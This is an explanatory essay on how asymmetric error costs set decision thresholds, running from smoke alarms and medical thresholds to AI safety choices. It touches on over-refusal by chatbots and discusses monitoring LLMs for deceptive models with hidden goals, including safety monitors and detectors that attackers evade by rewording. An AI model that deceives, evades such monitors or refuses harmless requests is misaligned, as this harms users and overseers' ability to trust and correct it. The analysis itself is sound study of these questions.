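# Asymmetric Error Costs in AI Safety Decisions, and When the Default Should Reverse

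## What does it mean to say one mistake is worse than another?

Anyone who has to act without knowing all the facts can make two kinds of mistake: treating something harmless as dangerous, or treating something dangerous as harmless. The two are rarely equally bad. When one does far more harm than the other, the error costs are asymmetric, and it can be sensible to accept many of the milder mistakes to avoid a few of the serious ones. Much of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, relies on arguments of this kind. Researchers who test AI models for deception tend to hold that missing a deceptive model is worse than suspecting an honest one. Companies that run chatbots refuse some harmless questions for fear of answering a harmful one, and people who want a pause in AI development argue that stopping too late would be worse than stopping too early.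 These claims may well be right, but they leave out, among other things, how much worse one mistake is than the other and how often each would happen. The terms for describing these things are older than AI, and a household smoke alarm is enough to introduce them.

### Four outcomes

Either there is a fire or there isn't, and either the alarm sounds or it doesn't.

| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
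| **Alarm sounds** | Correct alarm: people get out | False alarm: burnt toast, a broken night |
| **Alarm silent** | Miss: the fire spreads unnoticed | Correct silence: nothing happens |

Statisticians call a false alarm a false positive and a miss a false negative.

These outcomes occur in very unequal numbers in real homes. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sent interviewers to 1,060 households for its *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024). Of the households with smoke alarms, 42 percent said that one had gone off in the past twelve months when there was no fire, and most of them blamed cooking. Only 3 percent (39 households) reported an accidental fire, and the alarm alerted 21 of them.

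The other 18 may not all have been misses. Most of those households said that too little smoke had reached the alarm to set it off, and only 5 thought there had been enough. If someone smothers a pan fire within seconds, the alarm's silence has done no harm. So before counting errors, someone has to decide which cases are dangerous enough to include, and that decision can change the error count a lot.

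### The basic measures

The *detection rate* is the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm. In the CPSC survey, it was 21 out of 39 fires, or 54 percent. Leaving out the fires that seemed to send too little smoke to the alarm, it was 21 out of 26, or 81 percent. The US National Fire Protection Association's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* similarly considers only fires large enough to trigger an alarm. In those fires, hardwired alarms operated 94 percent of the time and battery-powered ones 81 percent.

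The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm. Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024), in *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements*, measured it by cooking ten ordinary foods, from toast to bacon, without starting a fire, in a mock kitchen with a row of alarms on the ceiling. With the extractor hood off, older alarms with an ionization sensor went off in 43 percent of the cooking tests, and older photoelectric alarms, which respond to light scattered by smoke, in 12 percent. Placement matters as much as design. One model went off in 32 percent of tests from the usual distance, while two more units of the same model, mounted nearer the stove, went off in 83 and 93 percent. A false-alarm rate also means little without its denominator. These rates are per cooking session, and rates per day or per year would look quite different.

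The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are dangerous, before anyone runs a test. For accidental fires in the survey, it was about 3 percent per household per year, or roughly one in 12,000 per day.

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are real. The CPSC counted households rather than individual alarms, so its figures allow only a rough estimate. For every 42 households with at least one false alarm, fewer than 2 had a correct one, which suggests a precision below 5 percent. The true figure is probably well below that, since a household that sets off the alarm by burning toast is likely to do it again. People often confuse precision with the detection rate. An alarm that detects nearly every fire can still be wrong nearly every time it sounds, because cooking is much more common than fire.

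Unlike these measures, the *cost ratio* accounts for harm. It is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. A householder who would accept up to a thousand needless alarms to avoid one unnoticed fire has a cost ratio of 1,000. In *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018), the physician Randolph Nesse gives the example of a suspicious noise that might be a lion. Fleeing costs 100 calories and failing to flee from a real lion costs 10,000, so the cost ratio is 100 and running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 percent. Nesse uses the example to explain why the body's defences, such as anxiety and cough, so often activate needlessly. The ratio is easy to calculate here because both costs are in calories. The costs of a smoke alarm's errors are harder to compare, and the cost of a false alarm includes the chance that an irritated owner will remove the battery.

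### Why one error trades against the other

A smoke alarm takes a measurement, such as how much light the smoke in the air blocks, and sounds when the reading passes a *threshold*. Burnt toast and the early stages of a fire can give the same reading. With a lower threshold, the alarm will catch more fires and catch them sooner, but it will also go off more often for toast. Raising the threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed fires.

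Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, puts numbers on this. Picture the readings from harmless cases as one bell curve and the readings from dangerous cases as another, further to the right and partly overlapping it. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, measures the quality of the detector, and its symbol is *d′*. If the harmless curve centres on 0 and the threshold sits at *t*, then

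false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*t*) and detection rate = 1 − Φ(*t* − *d′*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Moving *t* pushes both rates up or both down. Only a larger *d′* lets one rate improve while the other stays put.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an experiment in which participants looked for faulty products with the help of one of two alarm systems, a weaker one with a *d′* of 1.05 and a better one with a *d′* of 2.6. With the threshold midway between the curves, the weaker system catches 70 percent of faults and flags 30 percent of good products. If the factory wants it to catch 90 percent of faults, the formulas give a false-alarm rate of 59 percent. The better system catches 90 percent with a false-alarm rate of about 10 percent, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds than the weaker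 system does at its midway threshold. The better system still has a trade-off, because raising its detection rate to 99 percent raises its false-alarm rate to 39 percent.

Half the products in that experiment were faulty, which helped the better system reach 90 percent precision. If only 10 products in 1,000 were faulty, the same system, with the same error rates, would flag 9 of the 10 along with about 99 of the 990 good ones, and its precision would drop to 8 percent.

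Fire engineers have faced the same trade-off. Tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, showed that the average time to escape a flaming house fire had fallen from 17 minutes in the 1970s to about 3. Alarms therefore had to sound earlier, but earlier detection tends to bring more nuisance alarms, according to NIST's *Upgraded smoke alarm performance standards (2010s)*. To limit both errors, the new US standard requires an alarm to respond to flaming foam and to smouldering foam, but to ignore two broiling hamburgers. When NIST put a group of older alarms through all three tests in 2016, none passed.

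According to NIST's *Protection From Fire Risks* (2026), the new alarms detect fires sooner without causing more nuisance alarms. The cooking tests roughly support the claim about nuisance alarms. With the hood off, the new models sounded in 31 percent of tests, a rate between those of the older photoelectric and ionization types, and Mensch and colleagues concluded that the new alarms as a group were not clearly better at ignoring cooking. The gain from better design therefore went almost entirely into detecting fires, though it could have gone into reducing nuisance alarms. A better detector widens the range of possible trade-offs between missed fires and nuisance alarms, but someone still has to choose among them.

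### What a default is

The evidence often doesn't settle a decision, and the *default* is what happens in that case. The *burden of proof* falls on whoever must supply the evidence to move the decision away from the default.

On 29 October 2024, the London Fire Brigade reversed one of its defaults. Until then, an automatic fire alarm in an office block had been enough to send an engine. Crews stopped attending these alarms in most non-residential buildings between 7am and 8.30pm unless a person also called to report a fire. The brigade made the change because, according to its *Automatic fire alarms* (2024), fewer than 1 percent of calls from automatic alarms in non-residential buildings turn out to be fires, and every needless trip takes firefighters away from real emergencies, prevention work and training.

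Crews still go without confirmation to homes, hospitals, care homes, hotels, prisons and schools, and to sites that store large amounts of dangerous substances. At night they go to every building. The brigade doesn't publish how much worse it considers a missed fire than a false alarm, but these exceptions strongly suggest that the answer depends on the building and the time. The old default stands where people may be asleep or unable to leave, or where a fire could spread to something worse, because missing a fire there would do more harm. An office at 3am may have nobody in it to confirm a fire, so requiring confirmation would be close to deciding not to come.

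### Can experts leave the costs to someone else?

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot just establish the facts and leave the consequences to other people. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and no evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, anyone would demand much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that number high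 enough.

Philosophers now discuss this as *inductive risk*, the chance of error that remains when evidence supports a conclusion without proving it. The phrase comes from Carl Hempel, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*.

In the best-known reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. For example, a physician deciding whether to inject a child with polio vaccine and a veterinarian deciding whether to inject a monkey both want to know whether the batch is free of active virus. Evidence strong enough to justify injecting the monkey could be too weak to justify injecting the child, so a scientist who simply declares the vaccine safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Always applying the strictest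 standard doesn't help, because that standard is wrong for every less serious use. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give both of them the probability and let each decide according to their own stakes.

Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that reporting a probability of 97 percent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 97 percent, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that this was among the most serious difficulties for his view. Heather Douglas raised a more practical objection in 2000, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous. Each borderline classification risks one error or the other, and scientists must make these classifications before they have a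 probability to report. The 18 silent alarms in the CPSC survey are a small household example. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

Even if Jeffrey is right about science, the physician still has to decide whether to inject the child. Jeffrey acknowledges this with the example of a frozen lake. Someone unsure whether the ice will hold can adjust a bet to match their doubts, but a skater "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". Similarly, a smoke alarm that displayed "7 percent chance of fire" would leave its owner to decide whether 7 percent is enough to get out of bed. Staying in bed is also a decision, and if there is a fire it is a miss. Jeffrey's reply therefore leaves the value judgement to whoever must act. When an AI company tests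 its own model and then decides whether to release it, the same people may fill the roles of scientist and physician.

It is still useful to keep the probability separate from the threshold, as Jeffrey's reply does, because one probability can inform several decisions. A 5 percent chance that a model is deceptive could justify reading its answers more closely but not deleting it.

### The AI decisions

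The same two errors turn up in four kinds of decision about AI:

- When developers check a model for deception, a false alarm is flagging an honest model or an honest answer as deceptive, and a miss is clearing one that is deceptive.
- When a chatbot company decides which requests to refuse, a false alarm is refusing someone whose request was harmless, known as over-refusal, and a miss is giving real help to someone who means harm.
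- When a company or a regulator decides whether to train or release a model, a false alarm is holding back one that would have done no serious harm, and a miss is going ahead with one that does.
- When governments or companies consider pausing AI development, a false alarm is a needless pause, and a miss is carrying on into a disaster that a pause would have prevented.

These decisions differ widely in how much data there is for estimating the probabilities involved. A popular chatbot receives so many requests that its operator can measure a false-alarm rate directly. Confirmed cases of models deceiving people on purpose are harder to collect, so estimates of a detection rate have to rely on staged examples. An industry-wide pause would happen a few times at most, so estimates of the probability of disaster have to rely on argument.

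## How do error costs determine when to act?

Suppose someone has estimated the probability that a case is dangerous and must either treat it as dangerous or let it pass. The standard advice in decision theory is to choose the option with the lower average loss, which sets a threshold probability above which they should treat the case as dangerous.

### From costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the case is dangerous, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Letting the case pass is a mistake only if the case is dangerous, so its average cost is *p* × C_miss. Treating it as dangerous is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so its average cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA. Treating the case as dangerous is therefore cheaper when

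(1 − *p*) × C_FA < *p* × C_miss.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (C_FA + C_miss) > C_FA, and so

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss) = 1 / (1 + cost ratio).

If the two errors are equally bad, the cost ratio is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent, which means going with whichever outcome is more likely. A cost ratio of 99 puts the threshold at 1 percent, and a ratio of 10,000 puts it at about 0.01 percent. Among cases exactly at the threshold, the cost ratio also equals the number of false alarms for every real danger.

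Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out this rule for machine learning, where the study of unequal error costs is called cost-sensitive classification. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40 percent, a $100 payment above 15 percent and a $10,000 payment above 2.1 percent. So it can be right to refuse a payment that is almost certainly legitimate. But the threshold never falls below about 2 percent, however large the payment, because the bank's earnings from legitimate payments also grow with their size.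 Higher stakes lower the threshold only when the cost of a miss grows faster than the cost of a false alarm.

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Even if a miss would be terrible, the threshold can't be set without estimating the cost of a false alarm. Assigning false alarms no cost makes the threshold zero, which means treating every case as dangerous.

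The bank example also drops the assumption that correct decisions cost nothing. In general, C_miss is how much worse it is to let a dangerous case pass than to stop it, and C_FA is how much worse it is to stop a harmless case than to let it pass. In Nesse's lion example, running away burns 100 calories even when the lion is real, so failing to run is worse by 9,900 calories rather than 10,000. The ratio C_miss/C_FA is therefore 99, and the threshold is exactly 1 percent.

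*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains how the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived the same formula for medicine. Their treatment threshold is 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This version makes it clear that the loss from failing to treat a sick patient is only the benefit that treatment would have brought. If the treatment doesn't work, *B* is zero and no probability of disease justifies treating.

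Doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds looked implausibly far from the ones they act on. Djulbegovic and colleagues attribute some of the gap to double counting. With recurrent blood clots, for example, the event that defines the disease is also the event that treatment should prevent, so it is easy to count its probability on both sides of the calculation. The same mistake is possible with AI. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion, 1 in 100 models with hidden goals would cause one, and a warning would let the developer prevent half of these disasters. If "dangerous" means having hidden goals, a miss costs $5 million on average. If it means going on to cause a disaster, a miss costs $500 million, but only a hundredth as many models are dangerous. Either definition works, but combining the probability of hidden goals with the $500 million makes the cost ratio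 a hundred times too high.

### What the evidence has to show

The probability *p* combines how common danger is in general with what a test found in this particular case. To separate them, it helps to use odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), so that a probability of 1 percent becomes odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then to act when the odds of danger exceed 1 / cost ratio. Bayes' rule gives those odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

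The likelihood ratio is how many times more often this evidence turns up in dangerous cases than in harmless ones. The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, *b*, and are *b* / (1 − *b*). Putting these together, it is worth acting when

likelihood ratio > (1 − *b*) / (*b* × cost ratio).

The table gives the likelihood ratio that evidence would have to exceed.

| Base rate | Cost ratio 1 | Cost ratio 99 | Cost ratio 10,000 |
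|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 101 | 1 |

Evidence that turns up equally often in dangerous and harmless cases has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds of danger. Where the number in the table is above 1, the default is to let the case pass, and where it is below 1, the default is to treat the case as dangerous. The default and the burden of proof reverse when the cost ratio equals the odds against danger. With a cost ratio of 10,000, the default is to treat a case as dangerous if one case in 100 is dangerous, but to let it pass if only one in 100,000 is.

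A detector's probabilities may not reflect the real base rate of danger, because developers often train detectors on data with a much higher share of dangerous cases. Elkan proved a correction formula that multiplies the detector's odds by the real odds of danger and divides by the odds in the training data. Suppose half the training examples were dangerous and the detector gives a new case a 90 percent chance of being dangerous, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 real case in 1,000 is dangerous, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, or a probability of just under 1 percent. A cost ratio of 99 would justify acting on the uncorrected figure but not on the corrected one. The proof assumes that dangerous cases look the same in training as in real use, which is doubtful when the training examples are staged or attackers change their wording to avoid detection.

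How much room the evidence has to override the default depends on the quality of the detector. For a detector whose readings follow two bell curves a distance *d′* apart, the likelihood ratio of a reading *x* is exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2). The best threshold for the reading is therefore

*t* = *d′*/2 + ln(required likelihood ratio) / *d′*.

The next table applies this to the two alarm systems from the factory experiment, supposing that 1 product in 100 is faulty.

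| Cost ratio | Better system (*d′* = 2.6) | Weaker system (*d′* = 1.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | flags 32% of faults and 0.1% of good products | flags almost nothing |
| 99 | flags 90% of faults and 10% of good products | flags 70% of faults and 30% of good products |
| 10,000 | flags 99.9% of faults and 68% of good products | flags almost everything |

At a cost ratio of 1 or 10,000, the factory would do about as well by following the default as by using the weaker system. When a detector is this weak, arguments about when to act are mostly about which default to choose, even if they appear to be about something else. The better system is still useful at 10,000, since it clears nearly a third of the good products while missing only 1 fault in 1,000.

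### Fixing an error rate instead

Often people can't agree on the costs of errors, or nobody knows the base rate. The approach Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the 1930s seems to need neither. It caps one error rate and then minimizes the other. For example, a company might decide to flag at most 5 percent of harmless requests, and then look for the detector and threshold that catch the largest share of dangerous ones within that limit. It can check the limit on harmless requests alone, without knowing how rare dangerous ones are.

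The choice of ceiling still implies a cost ratio. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the slope of the curve at any threshold is the likelihood ratio there. According to Nguyen, in *ROC Curves and AUC*, expected cost is lowest where this slope equals (1 − *b*) × C_FA / (*b* × C_miss). Rearranging gives the cost ratio for which a given threshold would be the best one:

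implied cost ratio = (1 − *b*) / (*b* × slope).

At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the better factory system catches 83 percent of faults, and the slope of its curve at that point is about 2.45. If half the products are faulty, the implied cost ratio of a miss to a false alarm is 0.4, so the factory is treating a false alarm as worse than a miss. The ratio is about 40 if 1 in 100 products is faulty, and about 4,000 if 1 in 10,000 is. A company that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5 percent while danger becomes a hundred times rarer is acting as if misses had become a hundred times worse relative to false alarms.

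Scientists face this problem with the 5 percent significance level, which caps how often studies report an effect when none exists. Neyman wrote in 1957 that the level should depend on the circumstances of each problem (Lakens, 2019), but social scientists settled on 5 percent almost everywhere. *Justify Your Alpha* recommends choosing a level that minimises or balances the rates of false positives and false negatives. That is better than following habit, but the calculation gives the expected cost of a decision only if it includes the base rate, meaning the prior probability that the hypothesis is true. *Error Costs When Testing at Multiple Alpha Levels* (2024) calls this the global method and distinguishes it from a local method, which only adds up the costs of the two error rates for a given effect and sample size.

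Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied the fixed-rate approach to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. While an LLM writes, a second source of information, usually another model, keeps estimating how likely the output is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time that estimate drops below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers take examples that already have labels and choose the most sensitive setting that keeps the false-alarm rate, counted per whole output, below a target *ε*. Since a sample could be lucky, their simpler method adds a margin. With *n* examples, it requires

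(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × measured error rate + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*.

The simpler method guarantees the target on average across possible samples, while a stricter one guarantees it for nearly every sample but requires a more conservative threshold.

These methods kept false alarms under control, but the number of misses depended heavily on the quality of the estimates, so the false-alarm rate alone couldn't show how well a monitor worked. In one experiment, the monitor looked for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. With the target near 30 percent, monitors that used a model trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90 percent of the wrong solutions from Mistral-7B, a small LLM, while monitors that relied on Mistral's own confidence in its words caught about half. For harmful text, the detection rate was close to 100 percent on a dataset whose training examples the checking model had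 learned from. It stayed below 80 percent on a set of attempts to provoke an LLM into bad behaviour, where the monitor used a general-purpose safety classifier.

The experiments also show how the same target can imply different error costs for different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90 percent of the mathematics problems and Mistral-7B solved 26 percent, so the odds against an error were 9 to 1 for Claude and about 0.35 to 1 for Mistral. If the two monitors' ROC curves had the same slope at the target, using that target for both would treat a missed error by Claude as about 26 times as costly as one by Mistral. That is hard to defend, since a wrong answer to the same problem does much the same harm whichever model wrote it.

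Schirmer and colleagues also fixed the miss rate and let the false-alarm rate vary. The monitors met their targets, but false alarms rose when the permitted miss rate was low. The researchers knew of no earlier LLM monitoring tool that guaranteed a miss rate. For this guarantee, *n* in the formula above counts only unsafe outputs, so promising a miss rate of 1 percent requires at least 99 of them, even if the monitor catches every one. It is easy to collect that many mathematical errors, but possibly no one has that many confirmed cases of deliberate deception.

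### When a closer look is possible

Schirmer and colleagues suggest that an alarm could send the output to a stronger checker or a human reviewer instead of triggering a refusal. Engineers call this a reject option. The best-known analysis is Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gives an optimal rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input.

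Suppose a review costs *e* and always reveals the truth. Reviewing is cheaper than letting the case pass when *e* < *p* × C_miss, and cheaper than treating it as dangerous when *e* < (1 − *p*) × C_FA. So review is the best choice when

*e* / C_miss < *p* < 1 − *e* / C_FA.

If the cost ratio is high, this range exists only when a review costs less than a false alarm. Above the range it is better to act without a review, and below it the case isn't worth reviewing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a similar pair of thresholds for medicine, a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold, between which a doctor should order a test before deciding whether to treat.

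A cheap review can make a disagreement about error costs irrelevant. Suppose a chatbot company thinks a request has a 0.5 percent chance of coming from a criminal. Refusing an honest customer costs $100, and a review costs $1. One manager thinks helping a criminal would cost $10,000, and another thinks it would cost $1 million. Their estimates imply these average costs:

| | If a miss costs $10,000 | If a miss costs $1 million |
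|---|---|---|
| Answer the request | $50 | $5,000 |
| Refuse it | $99.50 | $99.50 |
| Review it first | $1 | $1 |

Without a review, the first manager's cost ratio of 100 sets the threshold at about 1 percent, so the company should answer, while the second manager's ratio of 10,000 sets it at about 0.01 percent, so the company should refuse. If a review is available, both managers prefer it for this request and any other with a probability between 0.01 and 99 percent. They still disagree about requests between 0.0001 and 0.01 percent, which only the second manager would review. Those requests could be most of a popular chatbot's traffic, but the managers are now disagreeing about how many reviewers to hire.

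The example depends on reviews being cheap and accurate. At $60 a review, the manager with the lower estimate would rather answer, so the two managers disagree again. If reviewers miss 10 percent of criminals, a review costs the first manager $6 on average but the second $501, so the second goes back to refusing. For both to prefer reviewing, reviewers would have to miss fewer than about 2 percent of criminals, even if they never accused an honest customer.

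Adding reviewers doesn't help if they see only what the detector saw. Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, proves a simple version of this for an AI system that must either handle a task or pass it to someone else. Suppose a group of safe tasks and a group of fatal ones look identical in the limited information a detector sees. The detector will let through the same share of each group, so it can lower its miss rate on the fatal tasks only by stopping more of the safe ones. A useful reviewer therefore needs information the detector lacked, such as the user's earlier requests, the model's internal activity or the result of running its code. Qian also argues that engineers should be able to adjust the threshold for passing a task on as the stakes rise, rather than build it in as a constant.

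### Should a model learn the costs in training?

A developer who knows the cost ratio could apply it after training, by choosing a threshold, or build it into the training. The second option seems natural. If missing pneumonia is 99 times as bad as diagnosing it in a patient who doesn't have it, the developer could penalise the model 99 times as heavily for missing it.

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this on two tasks. They used a neural network to diagnose disease from 91,324 chest X-rays, and a vision transformer, a more recent type of image model, to recognise everyday objects in the CIFAR datasets. In each experiment, they gave one class, such as pneumonia or pictures of cats, 99 times the weight of any other. They trained one version of the model with these weights. They trained another with equal weights, then adjusted its probabilities by multiplying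 each class's probability by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With two classes, this turns a 1 percent chance of pneumonia into 50 percent, so choosing the class with the higher adjusted probability is the same as using the 1 percent threshold.

They ran each version five times and judged both by the weighted costs. The weighted loss measures how bad the probabilities were, and the weighted score measures how good the final classifications were.

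| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss: costs in training | Loss: costs afterwards | Score: costs in training | Score: costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (lung shadowing) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
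| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Neutral training followed by adjustment gave better probabilities every time, even on the measure that the weighted models were trained on. For every condition except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The effect on classifications was smaller: pneumonia classification improved by about 6 percent, and two of the conditions didn't change.

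Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things a model does in training: learning to tell cases apart and choosing what to answer. The weights push the answers in the right direction but weaken the incentive to learn. In a two-class version with a 99 to 1 weighting, the best answer is 92 percent for an image with a 10 percent chance of pneumonia and 99 percent for an image with a 50 percent chance. A model that learns to tell these images apart can barely change its answers, so it gains little from learning. In the extreme case where only one class counts, the model can always answer with that class without looking at the image.

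The costs still matter. When the researchers left the neutral pneumonia model's probabilities unadjusted, it did worse than the model with weighted training. For simple yes-or-no detectors, the advantage of waiting until after training to apply the costs may also be small. Earlier work by some of the same researchers on pneumonia alone found economically small effects. According to Autor and colleagues, Vanderschueren concluded in *Predict then optimize or predict and optimize* that including the costs in the decision matters more than the stage at which they are included. Weighted training might do better where the early learning is very easy. The experiments tested image classifiers, so they are at most suggestive about chatbots that learn to refuse requests.

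Elkan had recommended neutral training in 2001 for a milder reason: changing the balance of the training data had little effect on the standard methods of the time. Rebalancing can also waste data. To get a 1 percent threshold from a learner that normally uses 50 percent, Elkan's formula requires discarding all but 1 in 99 of the harmless examples, unless the learner can give them less weight instead. A neutral model also helps with safety decisions because a company that revises its cost ratio can move the threshold the same day, whereas a model trained with the old ratio may need correction or retraining. Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian could share one neutral model and each apply their own costs to it.

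### What can reverse a decision

Small changes can reverse a decision near the threshold. Consider a detector that catches 90 percent of dangerous cases and flags 10 percent of harmless ones, so that a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. If 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, a flagged case has a 0.9 percent chance of being dangerous. With a cost ratio of 99, the threshold is 1 percent, so the right decision is to let the case pass. Each row below changes only one factor.

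| Change | Chance that a flagged case is dangerous | Threshold for acting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 1% | Let it pass |
| Cost ratio doubles to 198 | 0.9% | 0.5% | Treat as dangerous |
| Base rate doubles to 1 in 500 | 1.8% | 1% | Treat as dangerous |
| False-alarm rate halves to 5% | 1.8% | 1% | Treat as dangerous |
| Accurate review becomes available at a tenth of the cost of a false alarm | 0.9% | 0.1% for review | Review |

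Two people may disagree about such a case even if they agree on how bad a miss would be. One may think danger is twice as common, trust the detector more, or know of a check the other hasn't considered.

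## What would justify treating one error as worse?

Anyone who proposes a cost ratio needs a reason for it. The usual reasons are that one error does more harm, that nobody can undo it, that nothing else will correct it, or that it wrongs someone in a way the other error doesn't. Each reason fails under conditions that are easy to overlook. These reasons also don't always favour caution, since lawyers and economists have used them to argue for letting doubtful cases pass.

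### Greater harm

The most familiar reason is that one error does more damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) observes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that people buy smoke alarms and insurance and wear seat belts even though an accident is unlikely. Insurance also shows that the same financial loss can harm some people more than others, and so justify more caution from them. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The average loss is $300, yet many owners would pay $500 to insure it because losing the house would ruin them. A company that owns ten thousand such houses has much less reason to pay extra.

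This reason fails if someone counts all the harm from one error but only part of the harm from the other. When a medicines regulator approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and can sue. When it holds back a good drug, some patients die of a disease the drug would have cured, and few of their families ever learn that it could have saved them. A comparison that leaves out these patients will make the cost ratio too high.

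### Irreversibility, when there is more to learn

Losing something permanently is usually worse than losing it for a while, and an irreversible choice also prevents people from acting on what they learn later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that keeping a choice open therefore has a value of its own, even for people who don't mind risk. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value", or option value for short, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

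Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam. It can build in either of two periods, but it can never restore the valley afterward. The dam would earn $30 million in each period. Left unflooded, the valley would earn $20 million from visitors in the first period. Its value in the second depends on a rare plant that has a 25 percent chance of yielding a medicine. The valley would be worth $100 million if it does and nothing if it doesn't.

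| Plan | First period | Second period (average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Preserve the valley in both periods | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Wait, learn about the plant, then choose | 20 | 47.5 | 67.5 |

If no new information is coming, the government should build now. If botanists will find out whether the plant is useful before the second period, it should wait, because it can then keep the valley if the plant is useful and build if it isn't. The expected value of doing so is $47.5 million (0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 30). The option value is $17.5 million, the difference between waiting with the botanists' answer and waiting without it, which exceeds the $10 million in earnings lost by waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that one should commit only when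 the costs of deferring exceed the expected value of the information.

The prospect of learning also lowers the threshold. The government should preserve the valley only if the chance of a medicine is above 40 percent when it can't expect to learn more, but waiting for information is worthwhile whenever the chance is above about 14 percent. Many small chances still fall below that threshold and don't justify waiting.

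The case for waiting fails if learning is too unlikely. If the botanists have only an even chance of reaching an answer, the option value falls to $8.75 million and the government should build. It should also build if the botanists can study the plant only by clearing the valley, since they would then learn nothing by waiting. Developers would likewise learn nothing by holding back an AI model whose faults showed up only after release.

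Waiting may be irreversible too. Suppose the money for the dam will go elsewhere unless the government builds now. Waiting is then worth only $45 million, because the government can't build later if the plant proves useless. The OECD similarly notes that when a policy requires equipment with only one use, such as fishing fleets, nobody can easily recover the money. The case for pausing AI development therefore depends partly on whether a pause could be undone.

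All-or-nothing choices like the dam are the simplest kind. When people can choose how much to commit, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour committing less. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it favours committing less in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but not for people who are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

### When one error corrects itself

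An error also does less harm if it will be corrected without the decision maker's help. The best-known argument of this kind comes from antitrust, the law against monopolies and price-fixing. In antitrust, a false alarm is condemning a harmless business practice, and a miss is allowing a harmful one. Easterbrook (1984), in *Limits of Antitrust*, argued that misses correct themselves, because a monopolist's high prices attract competitors. False alarms last longer, because once the Supreme Court has condemned a useful practice, lower courts follow the precedent, and the benefits "may be lost for good". He concluded that courts should lean towards permitting business practices.

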